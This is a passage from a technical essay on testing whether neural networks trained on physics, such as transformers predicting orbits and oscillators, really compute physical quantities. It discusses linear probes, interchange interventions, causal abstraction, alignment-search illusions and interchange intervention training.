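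However, the approximation is less accurate when the force changes quickly. On an orbit with a semi-major axis of 1 and an eccentricity of 0.4, it gives a force of 2.69 at the closest approach instead of the true 2.78. On the smallest and most elongated orbit in the data, it gives 19 instead of 100. Because R² gives most weight to the strongest forces, the approximation alone probably cannot explain a score of 0.999 on the full range of orbits.

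The fixed value of *GM* may also explain a good part of the score, because it makes the force a function of the current position alone. A layer contains many nonlinear functions of that position, which a linear probe could combine into a good approximation of the force. Applying the same probe to an untrained network would show how much this contributes, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a test. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the long-context network also received the current position and scored only 0.9, so the short context did make the force easier to decode.

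The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses, so the network would need at least three positions to predict a planet's motion. Two positions give only the planet's approximate velocity. With a third, the network could estimate the acceleration and, from that, the star's mass.

### What the two studies leave untested

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues tested a network after fine-tuning, which changes its weights. Their results show that the original network did not transfer easily to predicting forces, but they do not show how it predicted orbits. Liu and colleagues examined networks without changing them, but they used only linear probes, which can decode a force that the network does not use. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* contrasts "fitting elliptical parameters" with "computing gravitational forces". Both phrases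 describe what the networks do, which linear probes cannot establish.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that a probe can miss errors in a model's predictions. They simulated a cart balancing a pole and used the true state as the model's internal representation, but added noise to the model's predictions of how the state changes. A probe still decoded the state with R² = 1, while a controller that planned with the model performed worse as the noise increased.

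An intervention would be a stronger test. Editing the short-context network's activity to raise the force reading in the *x* direction by 1 should raise the predicted *x* coordinate by *Δt*², or 0.04. Editing the ellipse's orientation in the long-context network's activity should rotate the whole predicted orbit. Neither study tried either edit, but other researchers have made similar interventions. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a test of whether a transformer that predicts dynamical systems uses a system's parameter. The researchers replaced an attention layer's output with its output for a different parameter value and measured how far the prediction moved towards the one for that value. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), pushing the activity of three video-generating models along a direction found by a probe made balls roll right instead of left.

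### Follow-up experiments

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues trained transformers of about the same size as Vafa and colleagues' on 100,000 systems with one planet each, again using bins and a long context. In four versions that received or predicted positions relative to the star, a linear probe for acceleration had an error of about 0.99, where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. This is far worse than the R² of 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with a long context, but the experiments differed in several ways. For example, Christou and colleagues used bins instead of coordinates, and their stars' masses varied.

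They also fine-tuned their basic transformer on 25 force values per orbit. Across five trainings, the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces averaged 0.29, where 1 means the right direction and 0 a right angle. Even this low score may overstate what the network learned, because a constant prediction can score as well. In a separate test on one selected orbit, with networks that had learned forces during their original training, replacing all the predictions with their average raised the cosine from 0.37 to 0.39.

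In another experiment, the network also had to predict the planet's angular momentum during its original training. Like the ellipse parameters, this quantity stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of the predicted positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², but much of the difference comes from one very poor training run without the extra task. The median fell only from 0.18 to 0.13 AU². The force directions predicted after fine-tuning did not improve.

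Christou and colleagues also added a second planet that did not change the force on the first. For a version of the network that predicted positions relative to the star, the error for the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04 AU², about the same error as assuming the planet never moves. This shows that the network did not calculate each planet's motion separately, but its training data included no systems with two planets.

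In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on his own paper, Liu argues that Vafa and colleagues' transformer was a valid model of the world that had learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's. This is plausible, and it would explain why the transformer had trouble with forces, which are a complicated function of the ellipse parameters. But the evidence is indirect. For that transformer, his paper reports only probes of the embeddings, and the results on ellipse parameters come from smaller-scale experiments that used coordinates instead of bins.

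Liu points out that many solutions can work equally well when a network has only one task. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where continuing an ellipse would fail but Newton's laws still apply. He also suggests designing transformers so that some attention heads attend only to recent positions while others attend to the whole past. He considers a strict limit on context length undesirable for predictions that must stay consistent over long periods, and this design would avoid one. It would also remove the bottleneck, because the network could predict orbits without relying on the restricted heads.

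## Whether unconstrained networks can meet the same standard

Together, the constrained networks suggest a standard with three parts: the network's output must pass through the variable, the variable must match the physical quantity up to a stated transformation, and a person must be able to read it out. SciNet's design and accuracy establish the first part without further tests. A standard transformer's design does not guarantee that part, so experiments have to establish all three.

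A researcher can show that the output passes through a variable by changing the variable inside the network and checking that the output changes as the physics predicts, then deleting it and checking that the predictions get worse. To show that the variable matches the physics, the researcher also has to work out how the same edits would change the output if the network used a rival variable, since several variables can give the same predictions on ordinary inputs. Reading out the variable requires a simple map from the network's activity to the quantity that also works on new inputs. It also requires a hypothesis, because researchers who use probes have to know in advance what to look for, as *From Kepler to Newton* acknowledges.

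### Swapping a frequency between two oscillators

The most direct test is an interchange intervention, the swap that distinguished the two networks that add three numbers. Take an undamped mass on a spring with position *x*, velocity *v* and angular frequency *ω*. After a time *Δt*, its position is

*x*′ = *x* cos(*ωΔt*) + (*v*/*ω*) sin(*ωΔt*).

Suppose a network receives an oscillator's past positions and velocities and predicts its position one second later. A physicist suspects that the network works out *ω* from the past and then applies this formula to the current state. The test works like this:

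1. Run the network on a *base* oscillator, which is momentarily at rest at 1 metre and has *ω* = π/3, or 60° per second. Its next position is 0.5.
2. Run the network on a *source* oscillator, which passes through 0 at 1 metre per second and has *ω* = π/2, or 90° per second. Its next position is 0.637.
3. Run the base again, but replace the activity that supposedly holds *ω* with the source's activity. Leave everything else unchanged.
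4. Make the same swap in the formula. The base's position and velocity with the source's frequency give cos 90° = 0.
5. Compare the two results, and repeat for many pairs of oscillators.

The correct answer after the swap differs from both oscillators' own next positions, so the network cannot pass by ignoring the swap or by copying the source's prediction.

The swap can also distinguish networks that agree on every ordinary input. An undamped oscillator's positions satisfy

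next = 2 cos(*ωΔt*) × current − previous,

so a second network could compute the coefficient 2 cos(*ωΔt*) and apply it to the last two positions. The base's previous position was 0.5, and the source's coefficient is 0, so the swap now gives 0 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

| | Network that uses *ω*, position and velocity | Network that uses 2 cos(*ωΔt*) and two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the base | 0.5 | 0.5 |
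| Prediction for the source | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Base with the source's frequency variable | 0 | −0.5 |

Both networks contain the frequency in some form and predict perfectly. Only the swap shows which calculation each one performs.

### Causal abstraction

If every possible swap gives the same output as the physical model, the physical model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one of its variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this relation to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

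Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons often fails. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to a layer's activity, swap some of the coordinates between two inputs, and apply the inverse map before running the remaining layers. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that do so on new pairs of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Rotating a layer's activity revealed the expected algorithm, which grouping the neurons had not.

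*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two models can produce matching outputs under corresponding interventions without revealing where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, a researcher has to assign each one its own block of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the same network and causal model can have more than one such assignment.

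### Transformers and the harmonic oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, edited the internal activity of transformers trained on oscillators. They first developed their criteria on a simpler task, in which a transformer sees pairs of numbers related by *y* = *wx* and has to predict *y* for a new *x*. Even here an accurate network does not need *w*. It can compute (*y*₁/*x*₁) × *x*₂, which involves *w*, or (*x*₂/*x*₁) × *y*₁, which does not. They propose four criteria for saying that a network uses a quantity:

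1. A probe can predict the quantity from the network's activity.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also perform better.
3. The quantity explains almost all the variance in some part of the activity.
4. Editing the activity to represent a different value changes the output accordingly.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the third criterion weak causal evidence, but it is still a correlation because it involves no edit. The fourth criterion was much harder to meet. When they tried to set *w* to 0.5 in 25 transformers, the edit succeeded in 4, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. In some networks the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, because those networks had encoded *w*².

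For the oscillator, they trained 25 transformers with one to five layers on 5,000 series of positions and velocities. The frequency and the time step varied between series. They then looked for quantities from three numerical methods. All three use the matrix ***A***, which turns an oscillator's position and velocity into their rates of change:

- A *linear multistep* method combines several past states and uses ***A****Δt*.
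- A *Taylor expansion* adds up powers of ***A****Δt*. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the third power.
- The *matrix exponential*, e^(***A****Δt*), turns the current state exactly into the next one. Without damping, its entries are cos(*ωΔt*), sin(*ωΔt*)/*ω* and −*ω* sin(*ωΔt*).

| | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential | Matrix exponential, damped oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for reading the quantity from the activity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
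| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Largest share of the activity's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 | no figure |

For the last row, they replaced part of each network's activity with a reconstruction from the quantity alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, and the errors were about a tenth as large as with the other two methods. They also built reconstructions for a different time step or frequency and checked whether the predictions changed to match. The matrix exponential again worked best.

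Beating guessing is a weak standard, and 7 of the 25 networks did not meet it. The comparison between methods is also limited because all three quantities are functions of the same frequency and time step, so the scores mainly show which of these functions the networks store in a nearly linear form. Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this by generating artificial activity from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods scored about as well on the first and third criteria as they had on the real networks, so the evidence for them may be a by-product of the matrix exponential.

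They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, but they do not rule out that the transformers also use other methods, so the output may not have to pass through this matrix. With damping, all three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the activity's variance. One explanation they offer is that the network used a method not on their list, which this approach could not have identified.

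Later studies have not shown that unconstrained networks can meet the same standard. The 2026 orbit experiments used only linear probes, and when Liao and Cao edited the energy in their pendulum network, its predictions did not change to match.

### When a successful swap misleads

A failed swap is ambiguous when a network holds parallel copies of a quantity. If the network averages two copies of the frequency, swapping one moves the frequency only halfway to the source's value. A backup may also take over only when the first copy is missing, as McGrath and colleagues found in language models in 2023. Deleting the first copy can then have little effect even though the network normally uses it.

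A researcher can look for all the copies at once by working with a whole layer, since everything the later layers receive passes through it. Even then, a perfectly successful swap does not rule out a second copy, although one might expect that copy to still pull the output towards the base's value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a three-neuron network. For an input *x*, the neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals *x*.

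| | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, with input 3 | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Source, with input 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping the third neuron | 3, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping an equal mixture of the first two | 4, 1, 3 | 5 |

The last swap raises the sum of the first two neurons from 3 to 5 by adding 1 to each. The first neuron differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal operation. Changing both at once creates a route that the network never normally uses. The third neuron, which carries the input, still holds 3.

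Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model has to supply the missing name, Mary, in a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. Distributed alignment search found a direction inside one layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names. Swapping the activity along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average. When they left out the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 14%. Swapping the layer's whole inner activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

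A direction in the running total that passes between layers gave a more trustworthy result. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it, and the swap still reduced the preference by 128% without the disconnected part.

Large networks have many directions in which such illusions can arise. This layer has 3,072 inner neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. A bottleneck with no spare latents has no such directions.

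### Maps that can align anything

Rotations are a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm for it. Their proof needs a few further conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
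- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer can lead to every output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

These conditions are mild. The proof concerns networks that choose among separate outputs, such as a transformer that predicts a planet's position in bins.

Such an alignment is possible because each input produces distinct activity in every layer. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and place the result in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can select activity that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The map performs the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network, just as a flexible probe can compute a quantity that the network never computed.

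The problem also appears in practice. When Sutter and colleagues aligned language models with an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data.

One reply is to restrict the maps. In the same experiments, linear maps followed a model's real ability more closely as training went on, and came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe a network encodes the relevant information linearly. Linear encoding is often doubtful in physics, as with the energy in Liao and Cao's two-number bottleneck.

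Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates did. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, even though they could control its answer, but it is not proof, because the model may have compensated for the deletion.

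A parasite feature links a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. For a ball dropped in a vacuum, the ball's mass may be decodable from the network's activity, and some other direction surely affects the predicted height. If a linear map joins the two, swapping the mass could change the predicted height and falsely suggest that the network has learned that heavier balls fall faster.

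A parasite feature is faulty because its map joins two causally unrelated directions, neither of which has to be disconnected from the output. This matters because Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov in 2024 that using a disconnected direction doesn't in itself make an edit wrong, since a real representation may lie partly along one. In both main examples, moving inputs around the two-dimensional space revealed the fault. The inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs along the other, whereas for a feature that the model really uses, both differed along the same direction.

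Another reply is to test whether the alignment generalizes. Geiger and colleagues accept that under unrestricted maps every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that few of these alignments explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the system does in new situations. For oscillators, a researcher could fit the map on some frequencies and test it on others, then repeat the search with an untrained network and with a false law of motion. If the maps found in those cases do equally well, success on the trained network is weak evidence for the alignment.

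Geiger and colleagues also require that a representation can be wrong, which suggests a check that doesn't involve editing the network. When the network mispredicts an oscillator's next position, the frequency read from its activity should be wrong in the direction that explains the error.

### Training a network to have the structure

Instead of searching a finished network for a variable, researchers can train the network to have one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which works as follows:

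1. The researcher writes down a causal model and assigns a fixed part of the network to each variable.
2. The network trains on its ordinary task.
3. During training, the procedure also swaps those parts between pairs of inputs and calculates what the causal model would output after the same swap.
4. Gradient descent lowers both the ordinary error and the error after swaps.

In the oscillator example, the researcher might reserve eight neurons for *ω*. The correct output after the swap is 0, so training would penalize a network that uses the last two positions and outputs −0.5. If the swap error reaches zero for every pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. A second copy of the frequency may still exist elsewhere, but it has no net effect on the output.

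The method needs no special architecture. The software library *pyvene* (2024) includes an example that applies it to a layer of GPT-2. The original tests covered images, navigation commands and inference between sentences. Networks trained this way outperformed those trained with multi-task objectives or data augmentation, and they followed the intended causal model more closely. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used a causal model of how the body regulates blood sugar, with data from a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The resulting network predicted glucose levels after meals better than a standard one.

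Interchange intervention training can make an unconstrained network meet the standard, but only for physics that is already known. A bottleneck only requires the researcher to choose how many numbers may pass, whereas this training requires the correct output for every swap. For an oscillator, that means knowing how the frequency determines the motion. The method therefore cannot be used to discover an unknown force, and its success does not show that ordinary training would have led to the same variable.

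### Whether one standard should apply to all networks

The case for a single standard is that a claim about what a network uses means the same thing whatever its architecture, so interventions should replace the guarantee when the design doesn't provide one. Swaps on a sample of inputs are weaker evidence than a proof about the architecture. But that proof covers only the first part of the standard, so constrained networks would also need further tests, such as swapping SciNet's latents between pendulums.

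A different view is that unconstrained networks need a looser standard, because several sets of variables can predict equally well and a network may have no reason to choose the physicist's. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same network. But networks may have less freedom in their choice of variables than this suggests. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) concludes that if the activity of two networks with similar layers matches up to a linear map in adjacent layers, it must also match axis by axis, apart from order and scale. This assumes that the task is hard enough and that the networks make real use of their nonlinear functions. Different networks' variables would then agree with each other, though not necessarily with a physicist's.

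Constrained networks have the same ambiguity, so the standard allows a stated transformation. A looser standard would lose information about which variables each of the two oscillator networks uses. A swap can determine this even though their variables are equally good for prediction.

Vafa and colleagues prefer to test behaviour because, they argue, the internal mechanisms of large models are hard to understand, and even a correct account of them may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Every learning method favours some ways of extrapolating over others, so they examine how a model extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model will be useful for new problems in physics. It cannot replace the first part of the standard, because two networks can behave identically while computing their answers from different variables.

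The remaining objection is that the constrained networks may show only what their designers built in. This is partly true. Lemos and colleagues' solar-system network contained two of Newton's laws before training, and PIG'N'PI divides by the mass because its designers included that step. But designs vary in how much they supply. The graph network with short messages was built to pass a vector between each pair of particles, but it had to learn from data how that vector depends on distance, mass or charge. The unconstrained network predicted about as well, but its largest message components did not show the force.

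The objection also applies to studies of unconstrained networks, because the researcher's assumptions enter during the analysis instead. Distributed alignment search starts with an algorithm the researcher supplies, then trains a map to make the network fit it. Kantamneni and colleagues could find only the methods on their list, and Liu and colleagues obtained force-like activity by limiting the transformer to two positions.

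Built-in assumptions are also less of a problem if the data can contradict them. For example, the Hamiltonian network's high test loss on the real pendulum was a sign of friction. An alignment map flexible enough to fit any algorithm could not have shown that an assumption was wrong in this way.
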